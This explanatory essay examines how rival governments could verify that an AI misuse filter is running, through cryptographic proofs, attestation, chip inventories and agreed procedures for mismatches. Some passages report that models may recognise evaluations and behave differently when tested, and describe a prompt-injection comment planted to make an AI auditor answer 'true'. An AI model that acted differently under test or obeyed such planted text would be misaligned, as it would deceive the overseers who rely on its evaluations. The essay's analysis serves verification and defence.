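Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and drops the integer version of the model. A would serve its model as usual, commit to the numbers it computed, and prove for randomly chosen pieces of the computation that each result was within the rounding error of a correct one. At the default setting, however, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

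This may be good enough for Song's purpose of catching companies that secretly run a cheaper model, since a company saves little money by replacing a few words. But A's intelligence service isn't trying to save money, and it may want to change only a few words. The evidence is also preliminary. A full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song lists the zero-knowledge property of this faster version as an open problem.

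### Proving a test score

A and B may care more about how well the filter works than about any one verdict. Suppose B wants evidence that A's private filter blocks at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Liang and colleagues describe a protocol that would work like this:

1. B decides how to calculate the score and which scores are acceptable.
2. A commits to the filter's weights.
3. B chooses the 1,000 test requests and sends them to A.
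4. A runs the filter and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.

The order of the steps stops A from training the filter on the test. The same method could check whether a model treats two groups of people alike, or whether it has memorized a particular text. But A sees the questions in step 3, so B can use each set for only one fair test. A also learns what B knows about nerve agents. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* hides the questions as well, though both sides have to trust a chip.

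Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, and that checking takes under half a second. They added up separate measurements of each operation on synthetic data, so a complete system might be slower. Committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so committing to A's 500 billion weights would take 17 to 20 hours for each version of the model. The commitment also relies on the discrete logarithm problem for elliptic curves, so the disputed preprint from Bochum is relevant. FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead.

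Proving how A trained a model is much harder. According to Liang and colleagues, a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds per training step for an image network of 10 million parameters. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years. ZKAudit, another system for auditing private models, took 328 seconds per step on a smaller network. Proving a test score avoids this delay because the time it takes doesn't depend on the length of training. But a test score shows only how the finished model performs, so it can't confirm that A kept a promise to leave certain data out.

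### Hiding the architecture

In most of these systems $C$ is public, so B learns the number of layers, their widths and how they are connected. For a frontier model these are valuable secrets. Even if A hides $C$, B could still estimate the model's size from the length of the proof or the time A took to make it, because a larger model produces more equations.

Song wants to hide all of this by fixing a public upper limit on size and making every proof look as if it came from a model within that limit. The current design still reveals the rough dimensions of an ordinary model, and Song has left hiding the type of architecture for later. Failed proofs can also leak information. If rounding differences sometimes prevent A from producing a proof, those failures depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so B could learn something by sending many requests and noting which proofs never arrive.

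A hidden program also makes the proof less meaningful. If B doesn't know what $F$ is, a proof that "the committed program returned allow" could describe a program that always returns "allow". A and B should therefore make the filter's architecture public and use the more demanding methods only for the model behind it.

### Is it the right statement?

Even when a proof is perfect, B must still decide whether the statement is worth proving. If A proves that its filter scored a request below 0.99 when the agreed threshold was 0.50, the proof is correct but useless, because the score could still be above 0.50. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the broader point that showing a model scores below some limit on a risk test does not establish that the limit addresses the original concern. That needs a separate analysis.

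A proof also does not show that the committed model handles all the traffic. Song states explicitly that such a proof shows possession of a valid computation, regardless of which machine did the work. B would receive a valid proof for every request that A chose to disclose, but would still need the network taps to learn about the others.

### An AI auditor that can give four answers

Some questions are hard to write as equations. For example, B might want to know whether A's secret code contains a way around the gateway. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes that an AI auditor running in a TEE read the private files. The auditor can list, search and read A's files, but its answer to B must be "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A signs a hash of its files before the audit starts, and both A and the auditor keep a hash chain of everything the auditor requests and receives, so A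 can't change a file during the audit.

With four possible answers, each question reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract secrets such as a 256-bit key. That holds for one session, but four sessions could be enough to extract the key. Architecture is even easier to extract. If A's model has at most 128 layers, B could find the exact number with seven yes-or-no questions. A would want to approve the questions first, an option Rowstron suggests.

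Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, with five questions about each. Audits took 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the auditor concluded every time that the code didn't implement the paper.

The auditor's other answers were less reliable. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete, so the choice of paper shouldn't have affected the answers. Yet 18 of those 63 answers changed. (That is 29%, though Rowstron reports less than 20%.) For five of the 21 projects, the auditor switched between yes and no on whether the code implemented its cryptography correctly. B would be asking similar questions about A's gateway.

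The method also requires kinds of trust that a zero-knowledge proof removes. Both sides have to trust the auditor's judgment and the TEE, which Rowstron only emulated in the tests. In those tests, the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet, so A would have to trust Google with its secrets. A smaller model could run inside the TEE, but it would probably be a worse auditor.

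A could also plant instructions in its own files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore problems and answer "true". Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text, and relies on the hash chain to preserve evidence of the trick that a court could later examine. This might deter cheating between companies, but there may be no such court for A and B, and A keeps the only copy of the files.

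## What a passed check does not show

Suppose A and B have solved every problem described so far. Every day for a year, A's hashes match the reference values, the chips sign their reports, the witnesses all see the same log, the replayed answers match the originals bit for bit, and the proofs verify. B then has good evidence that the agreed filter handled the requests that went through A's gateway.

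MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists what a government would want to know about a rival: where its AI chips are, how it uses them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do. Matching hashes help B check how A uses its chips, but only the chips B knows about. They don't show that the filter is effective, since it may be running and still let dangerous requests through. They also don't show that its coverage is complete, since A may run its model somewhere else without the filter. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier could have perfect tests and still not know about a hidden model that it ought to test.

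### An active filter may not be an effective one

A hash identifies a file but carries no useful information about what the file does. A filter that blocks every nerve-agent request and a filter that blocks nothing have equally random-looking hashes. B's confidence in the filter therefore comes from an argument like this:

```
Tested:     Filter F blocked dangerous requests in an evaluation.
Matched:    The filter on A's server has the same hash as F.
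Conclusion: The filter on A's server will block dangerous requests.
```

The hash supports only the middle line. The top line needs support from an evaluation, and the conclusion also depends on real requests resembling the ones in that evaluation.

A filter can get a perfect test score and still miss some dangerous requests. Suppose F blocks all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. A filter that misses a fraction $f$ of such requests gets a perfect score with probability $(1-f)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $f$ is 0.3%. B can therefore be 95% confident only that the filter misses less than 0.3%. If A receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, the filter could let through up to three a day, or about 1,100 a year, even though every check passes.

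That calculation overstates the filter's protection, because the test measures an average, while someone who wants a nerve agent will keep rewording the question and needs only one version to get through. Some real filters are also much worse. The one that Jin and colleagues attested caught 54% of unsafe texts, and at that rate 460 of A's 1,000 dangerous requests would get through every day.

Matching hashes do let B rule out a change to the declared filter. If a model gives dangerous help, Baker and colleagues note, outsiders may want to know whether somebody removed its safeguards or whether the safeguards were never good enough. After a match, B can ask A to help improve the filter instead of accusing A of cheating.

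Safety mechanisms other than filters can also fail while active. For example, a barrier meant to keep an AI agent off the internet may run exactly the approved code and still have a flaw that lets the agent through.

### Models that recognize tests

A and B might want evidence about the model as well as the filter. Amodo Design suggests verifying, among other things, that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. A hash is very good at showing that it is that model, but it doesn't show how much passing the evaluations means. Passing may mean less if the model can tell when somebody is testing it.

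Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on chats.

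The experiment shows that models could often recognize tests when asked to, but not that they do so unasked or behave differently as a result. If a model did behave better during tests, B could not tell from the hash, because the same weights would produce both kinds of behavior. Models have become much more capable since 2025, so the 0.83 figure is probably out of date.

B has an advantage over most evaluators because it could judge A's model partly on its ordinary work. The network taps record real requests and answers, and the computers in the sealed room can later examine a sample of them. Nothing marked the sampled requests as special when the model answered them. However, this isn't enough to detect rare dangers. If 1,000 of A's 10 million daily requests are dangerous, a random sample of 2,995 will contain 0.3 dangerous requests on average. B would still need staged tests that are hard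 to distinguish from ordinary requests.

### When the approved version has a flaw

A fixed reference value can keep a flaw in place, because a repaired filter has a new hash and fails B's check until both states approve it. Flaws in hardware can last much longer. Baker and colleagues note that engineers usually can't repair a security flaw in a chip after it leaves the factory, although they can fix some faults in its firmware. In their example, replacing 4 million H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. A government might well keep using flawed chips to avoid that cost.

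Frequent updates avoid some of this but make B depend more on whoever approves them. Suppose the two states approve a new filter every week, and each review has a 2% chance of missing a serious flaw. (The rate is invented.) The chance that at least one bad version gets through in a year is

$$1-0.98^{52}\approx65\%.$$

A bad version may last only a week, which could still be better than a flaw that lasts for years. But the reviewers now matter more than the hash function, because every later check confirms only that A is running what they approved. In current chips, the hardware vendor usually decides which system software the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give that authority to a chosen verifier, so that B could stop relying on the vendor. A and B would then have to settle their dispute over who approves updates.

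### A claim about every machine

To show that its model runs the filter, A needs a good report from one server. To show that no model runs without the filter, A has to account for every machine that could run one, including machines that B has never heard of. In symbols, where $s$ is any server that A could use, the two claims are:

$$\exists s:\ \text{runs}(s)\wedge\text{filtered}(s)$$

$$\forall s:\ \text{runs}(s)\Rightarrow\text{filtered}(s)$$

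One example is enough to prove that some servers are filtered. The claim that every server is filtered is harder to prove, because the verifier must know that it has seen them all, and a single unfiltered server disproves it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

B can randomly sample only the traffic that passes a tap. If A runs all its unfiltered requests on machines without taps, B won't find any of them, however many samples it takes.

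Some rules are easier. If A promised only to run the model its customers had paid for, B would just need to check that A had described its declared work accurately. If A promised to own no more than a certain amount of computing power, B would need to look for undeclared chips but wouldn't need to know what any chip was doing. A's promise about the filter is harder, and Baker and colleagues divide this kind of problem into four tasks:

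- Check that the prover actually did the work it declared, as declared.
- Check that the declared work follows the rules.
- Check that the declared chips did no undeclared work.
- Check that there are no undeclared clusters of chips.

A needs to get past only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest. If B has a 95% chance of catching a violation at each of the first three and a 20% chance at the last, its overall chance of catching A is about 20%. Most of the cryptography in this field improves the first three checks, but raising the 95% to 99.9% would hardly change the overall chance.

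### Counting chips

Counting AI chips can help B check the claim about every machine. These chips are specialized and, in large numbers, take up a lot of space. Baker and colleagues think this makes them easier to account for than data or algorithms, which fit on a disk, or electricity, which has many other uses.

Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of accounting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency requires a complete list of the nuclear material at a facility. The agency looks for losses by comparing the list with what inspectors find, and it compares both with outside information, such as trade data and news reports. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with evidence the state doesn't control.

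A similar account for A might look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
delivered to A                  120,000 chips
in declared data centers       -104,000
destroyed under inspection      -15,200
unexplained                         800
```

The 800 unexplained chips are less than 1% of the total, and bad paperwork might account for all of them. But they could also run 50 copies of A's model at 16 chips each, and B has to rule that out.

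Krawec rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low for now, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. A public database of news reports, patent filings and chip shipments gets a high rating, since researchers could build one without any government's consent. Such a database wouldn't be enough alone, and Baker and colleagues treat open sources as a supplement for finding sites that deserve a closer look.

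An undeclared data center large enough to train a frontier model needs builders, suppliers and a lot of electricity. B must rule out such a site anywhere A could use one, including in countries that haven't signed the agreement but might rent out their chips, so an agreement between A and B alone wouldn't close this gap.

Copied weights are harder to rule out. Every copy has the same hash as the original, so a hash can't show how many there are, and A's 1 TB of weights would fit on one drive. B can't prove that no copy exists, but it can try to show that A has no unexplained chips to run one on. Even then, a thief might run A's model on somebody else's chips while A keeps its promise. RAND, an American research organization, argues that if AI systems improve rapidly, protecting weights well enough will require investment to start immediately. Baker and colleagues mention that A could encrypt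 its weights so that only monitored chips can read them, which might help against both hidden copies and theft if the chips were secure.

Small clusters mostly fall outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A lower limit would soon affect ordinary consumers, since 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s. By that measure, the 16 chips that can run A's model match the computing power of about 48 gaming cards. Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even without running at a large scale.

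Baker and colleagues at Oxford make the harsher assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency, so checks must cover small data centers too. Better algorithms and chips will also keep shrinking the cluster needed for a given violation. They therefore don't expect verification to permanently prevent any particular capability from spreading. They think it can give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defenses before other people acquire those systems.

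### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer is meant to cover all four tasks by itself, so that B still has some protection if another layer fails.

| Layer | How it helps with effectiveness | How it helps with completeness | Research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips certify test results | Chips certify all their work and refuse anything unapproved | Finding disguised models and data; matching finished chips to their designs; open security hardware that chip makers adopt |
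| Network taps | Separate trusted chips test the model | Traffic reveals undeclared work; tracking chips from the factory reveals undeclared clusters | Showing from traffic that a cluster did only the declared work; suitable taps; small clusters that both sides can secure |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Separate trusted chips test the model | Power use reveals undeclared work; locked servers refuse to do anything unapproved | Detecting forged records; predicting the power a job needs; suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures |
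| Whistleblower programs | Staff report faked results | Staff, builders and suppliers report hidden work | None listed |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal faked results | Inconsistent answers reveal hidden work | None listed |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for faked results | Agencies look for hidden work and sites | None listed |

All six layers help with completeness. They help less with effectiveness, because they can establish that a test was genuine but not that it was good. Baker and colleagues leave the quality of tests to separate research on evaluations and standards. Their list of research problems omits the last three layers, although they discuss lie detection for interviews and advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

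Baker and colleagues don't say how many years the preparation would take, but they expect the layers that rely on people to provide some assurance after relatively little of it. A state could probably get around the equipment until researchers made substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the problems in the table were receiving little or no attention. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years.

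Manufacturing could also take time. Baker and colleagues estimate that B might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data center to keep errors small, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would let more undeclared work go undetected.

The layers that rely on people work best when a violation requires many people. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is then 94% with 287 people, but under 10% with ten. The 1% is invented, and it would be lower for a state that picks loyal staff. AI could also reduce the number of people needed to develop a model. Baker and colleagues think that managers and the workers who build and maintain data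 centers would probably remain, but a single unfiltered copy of A's model requires few of either.

### What existing hardware can verify

The Oxford team judged how well states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and how well they could do it after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
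| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating the work done in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that existing hardware can support mostly involve sharing. The Oxford team says in its summary that they closely resemble earlier agreements on sensitive information and resources, and are about as easy to verify. They are limited politically because the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it receives.

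A's promise falls in the row for work done in data centers, which the Oxford team rates "No" today. To check it, B needs evidence about the data and code in A's computations without seeing either, and earlier agreements offer little guidance on how to get it. The "Yes" after five years depends on building new verification hardware and a data center that both sides trust. These ratings are expert judgments, since nobody has tested the full system.

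### Why partial checks may still be worthwhile

The checks can be useful to B even if they don't give it certainty. Without them, A could switch off the filter in all its data centers with almost no effort or expense. To evade them, A would have to assemble chips outside the declared total, find somewhere to run them, and keep everyone involved quiet. Baker and colleagues argue that even a weak check can help, because evading it may take more money and accomplices, which gives the other layers more to find.

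This extra cost helps to deter a covert adversary. If hiding the violation costs $k$, the earlier condition $p\times L>g$ becomes

$$p\times L>g-k.$$

Suppose A would gain 100 by cheating and lose 300 if caught, and B has a 20% chance of catching A. The expected loss, $p\times L$, is then only 60, so A will cheat. If hiding the violation reduces the gain from 100 to 50, A no longer benefits from cheating, even though B's chance of catching it is still 20%.

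The checks also make the work of B's intelligence agencies easier. According to the Oxford team, methods that don't need A's cooperation can reveal the broad outlines of its activities, such as investments in chips and power, but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. If taps and replays cover the declared data centers, the agencies can concentrate on finding undeclared ones, a task they are much better suited to. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US build a fully verifiable data center and also have its intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing.

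A partial check can also show B where to look next. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that a check needed soon only has to produce "enough signal to throw up a warning", not identify every piece of work conclusively. According to Baker and colleagues, B could then ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, request more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, demand that A switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. The more intrusive steps would be politically difficult, but B would have a specific reason to ask for them.

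This defense is convincing for a secret training run or a large unfiltered service, since both need many chips and people. It is much weaker if A's intelligence service wants one unfiltered copy of the model. Sixteen chips are easy to hide, and B would probably be most likely to learn about them from one of the few people who know.

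## Why rival governments may refuse or distrust the checks

A partial check can deter cheating only if both states allow it in their data centers and trust the results. They may refuse even if the engineering works. In early 1963, the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and the US wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the two sides had other differences too, and that the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

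Seismology alone couldn't settle the number of inspections, because governments have to decide for themselves how much deterrence is enough. In an invented example, the Soviet Union has 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and the US picks tremors to inspect at random, though real inspectors would pick the most suspicious ones. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. By the earlier condition for deterrence, with three inspections the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 3.7 times the gain from cheating. With seven, it would have to exceed 1.9 times the gain.

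### Monitoring that reassures and reveals

Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A state has to show enough to prove it is complying, but what it shows may help its rival in a later war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize from outside, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who comes to check it may see trade secrets.

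A data center is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and run software for an intelligence agency.

Even hashes reveal information about A. The tree head of A's daily log gives the number of requests, so B can track the growth of A's business. The root of the manifest changes whenever A updates its model, so B learns how often A updates it. The hashes from the network taps come faster when A is busy, and the number of attested servers indicates how many chips A has. Daley expects B to combine such clues with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. B can also store everything and analyze it again years later with better AI, so A has to worry about inferences that nobody can make yet.

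A can hide some of this. It could pad its log with dummy records, though B would then waste some of its samples on them. It could also publish a new manifest every Monday with fresh salts, so that the root changes whether or not the model has. Fresh salts would stop B from matching deployed models to tested ones in the registry, but A could restore this check with a zero-knowledge proof that the deployed model's commitment hides the same weights as one of the commitments marked "tested", without revealing which one. If A salts only the 32-byte root of the weights, the proof only has to cover a few hashes, so it should take little compute.

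Daley calls the general requirement filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a state.

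### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A restricts access because it fears spying. B is then less sure that A is complying, and opponents of the agreement within B use this doubt to demand more access. The demand makes A more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. Suppose B needs at least 40 units of access to be satisfied and A will tolerate up to 50, so they can agree on anything in between. New software lets B detect twice as much from each unit of access, but also infer three times as many secrets. B now needs only 20 units, but A will tolerate only about 17, so they can no longer agree.

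The domestic part of the cycle has a precedent in the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how well this hides the test depends on the rock, the construction and the other traces that digging leaves. Daley, citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made evasion look easiest, then treat any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. An opponent of A and B's agreement could do the same with the 16 hidden chips, which are a real weakness, without mentioning the risks of having no agreement.

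Daley proposes testing such objections before they come up in negotiations. The two sides would agree on what a cheater could do, disclose who is paying for each test, have others repeat it, and publish the conclusions with their uncertainty while keeping the evasion methods secret. This would make it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever agreement was close. The plan depends on a panel that both governments trust, and Daley expects it only to slow the cycle of objections.

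The argument is plausible, but it rests on history and political theory, since there has never been an AI agreement to study. Daley's example is also a harder case than A and B's because it requires each side to declare every training run above a certain size, which exposes plans for future models. A gateway that checks requests to a finished model exposes much less, so A might let B monitor the gateway even if A refused the rest.

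### Chips from a rival's country

A state may also refuse because it doesn't control the equipment. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology as mature enough to locate chips and shut them down remotely. The announcement contained no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

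In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that smuggling could be caught. Location verification would also be useful for a treaty, because a government needs to know that its rival's chips are in the declared data centers. China therefore first encountered one of the main tools of AI verification as a way for the US to enforce export controls against it.

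The dispute shows that a government can object to a monitoring feature before anyone has built it, and that the manufacturer's denial may not settle the matter. It doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, but the suspicion is hard to remove because proving that a finished chip has none is technically difficult.

The two countries' hardware may have become less alike since then. In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If A uses only its own country's chips, B will trust the chipmaker no more than China trusts Nvidia.

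A and B could rely instead on jointly built network taps, which work the same way regardless of which chips the data center uses. Leaving out any function that the agreement doesn't need would also help. A foreign government could shut down A's data center by withholding a license that its chips need to run, but it couldn't do so through a tap that only copies and hashes traffic. Hardware that blocks unapproved work protects better against cheating, but it gives A a much stronger reason to refuse the checks.

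### What does a failed check mean?

Suppose rival governments A and B install the checks, and the threshold file on one of A's servers later has the wrong hash. A may be cheating, but the cause may also be an interrupted update, an emergency patch that an engineer installed without approval, or a failing disk.

How worried should B be? Suppose B thinks there is a 2% chance that A is cheating in any given month. Cheating would produce a mismatch in half of the months in which it happened, while honest faults produce one in 30% of the months in which A behaves. (These rates are invented.) After a month with a mismatch, the chance that A is cheating is

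$$\frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.3}\approx3\%.$$

So B has learned almost nothing from the mismatch. If the check caught every violation instead of half of them, the probability of a violation given a mismatch would rise only to about 6%. But if honest faults produced a mismatch in only 1% of months, it would rise to about 50%, even if the check still caught only half of violations. B may therefore gain more from making A's systems more reliable than from making its own detectors more sensitive.

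If B is too lenient, A can cheat and blame the mismatch on a fault. Suppose B detects 95% of violations but accepts A's story about a broken disk nine times out of ten. A then faces consequences for only 9.5% of its violations, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. B's government might also lose support at home, because opponents could point to every excused mismatch as a violation the government had ignored.

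Severity could end the agreement even if both states kept their promises. If each state has a 1% chance a month of an honest mismatch that nobody can explain, and the agreement ends at the first one, the chance that it ends within ten years is

$$1-0.99^{240}\approx91\%.$$

Severe penalties for honest errors would also teach A's engineers to hide their faults.

### Finding the cause

The hash helps B somewhat here, because A has to hand over a file that matches the unexpected hash and can't invent an innocent one afterwards without finding a second preimage. B already has the approved version of the common filter and its settings, so it can compare them with A's file byte by byte.

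| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Interrupted update | The file is an older approved version, or part of one |
| Unapproved patch | A supplies the source code, and both sides can compile it to the same hash |
| Hardware fault | The file has scattered errors, and they stop when A replaces the part |
| Cheating | A can't produce the file, or the change weakens the filter |

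A careful cheater would try to imitate one of the innocent causes. If the threshold file stores 0.50 as a 32-bit floating-point number, changing one particular bit turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. No request would score that high, so the filter would block nothing, and A could blame a faulty disk.

But A's 1 TB of weights contains $8\times10^{12}$ bits, compared with 32 for the threshold. If faults were equally likely to strike any stored bit, about 250 billion would hit the weights for every one that hit the threshold. Real faults aren't spread this evenly, since a bad disk damages whatever is on it. Even so, B should be far more suspicious of one wrong bit in the threshold than of a thousand in the weights. To judge such cases, the two sides need to know how often and in what ways honest systems fail, so they should record faults during a trial period before any penalties apply.

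Secret components are harder to investigate because B can't read them. If the hash of A's inference code doesn't match, the two sides would have to compare the files in the sealed room, or use a proof or an auditor that reveals only the result.

### An agreed procedure for mismatches

Daley thinks the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. A technical body run by both states would compare the records and request access when something looked wrong. The consequences would increase gradually, from closer inspection to suspending each other's access to markets. For A's filter, the procedure might look like this (the deadlines are invented):

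1. The server with the wrong hash stops taking requests immediately, and A leaves its disks and memory untouched.
2. Within 24 hours, A reports the mismatch to B and hands over the file.
3. Within three days, experts from both sides compare the file with the approved version and examine that server's recent traffic.
4. If they can't agree on a cause, B may sample ten times as many requests for the next month and send inspectors to the building.
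5. If they find a significant breach, or if A refuses one of these steps, the agreed consequences begin.
6. The two sides record the outcome in the ledger, so that neither can later describe the same fault differently.

The first step, stopping the faulty server, limits the harm while people argue. If one server in a hundred stops, A loses 1% of its capacity, which it can probably spare. A also gains less by lying about the cause, since it can't keep the server running during the investigation.

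A should get a milder response for reporting a fault before B finds it. But reporting shouldn't excuse everything, or A could switch off the filter for an hour, answer the requests it cared about, and then report a fault. The inspection of recent traffic in step 3 is meant to catch this.

B could abuse the procedure too. If any mismatch lets B's inspectors into A's data center, B has a reason to dispute every innocent explanation. A will therefore want to limit the number of visits, and the two states may argue over three or seven visits again. They could make that number matter less by allowing unlimited machine checks in the sealed room and keeping visits for cases those checks can't resolve.

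The procedure's greatest weakness is its speed. Daley warns that finding a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning. With a filter, the harmful answer gets out within seconds, and no investigation can retrieve it. The procedure can only prevent further harmful answers and penalize A for the first.

### Leaders and laggards

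A state that is ahead may not want an agreement. Daley thinks the US and China might accept monitoring if each wanted warning of the other's progress and neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead could become permanent, the leading state would give up some of its advantage by warning the other side.

Suppose the leader values a permanent lead at 1,000 and freedom from surprises at 15. If monitoring reduces its chance of a permanent lead by one percentage point, it loses 10 and gains 15, so it should agree. If the reduction is two points, it loses 20 and should refuse. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example illustrates how a small change in beliefs about the race can change a government's answer even when the technology stays the same.

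American officials talk as if the AI race can be won. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and President Trump, using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", as saying "whoever wins SI wins". An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The analysis also argues that treating AI as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap is a category error, since AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

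This is a good objection to a cap on AI capability, but it is a weaker objection to A and B's promise, which does not involve counting anything. A can train models as large as it likes and still run the filter. The objection does apply to the checks, because a state that sees AI mainly as an industrial competition will care a great deal about anything its rival learns from them.

A state that is behind in AI may see verification as containment, particularly if the leader writes the tests and controls the supply of chips. Dong cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first offered only to select institutions, and argues that such access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. The timing of US policy could add to this suspicion. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced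 AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Some Chinese scientists have similar reasons for rejecting the calls to slow AI development in essays by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report on a forum in Hong Kong, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market conditions, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake, should determine the pace.

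But neither rejected safety rules. Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and Gong would require safety standards and incident reporting, as in civil aviation. Both ideas are closer to A and B's filter than to a cap on training. They come from advisers rather than negotiators, so they show only that some influential people in China might support a narrow agreement.

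The choice of promise can reduce both states' fears. A freeze on new chips would preserve today's gap, which suits the leader. A ceiling on the size of training runs would restrain the leader first and let the laggard catch up. A misuse filter does not favor either side in these ways, and it needs only a small fraction of the computing that the model uses. Dong also wants the two sides to design the verification together and to keep it continuous and independent. If the same gateway and taps went into American and Chinese data centers on the same day, it would be harder for either side to call them containment.

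### The talks of 2026

The US and China are talking about AI, but not yet about checks like these. They held their first official AI dialogue of the year in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the dialogue, also negotiate tariffs, so the two governments could easily end up trading AI safety commitments for trade concessions.

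Later that month, Trump received Xi at the White House. In its account of the meeting, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The Chinese side said in its account that AI must stay under human control. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defense website, notes that none of this came with verification or enforcement. A verifier would have had nothing to check, because the two sides didn't agree to restrain anything.

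The analysis compares the plan to confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that the US and the Soviet Union took to avoid starting a war by accident. The best known is the hotline of 1963, which Washington used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added centers for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended these to cyber incidents. But states can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that an agreement called the Vienna Document required.

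An incident channel could still be a first step for A and B. They need somewhere to report a mismatch, and officials who know each other and have handled minor faults together would be better prepared for a serious one. But the channel wouldn't provide the evidence they need to decide who is right.

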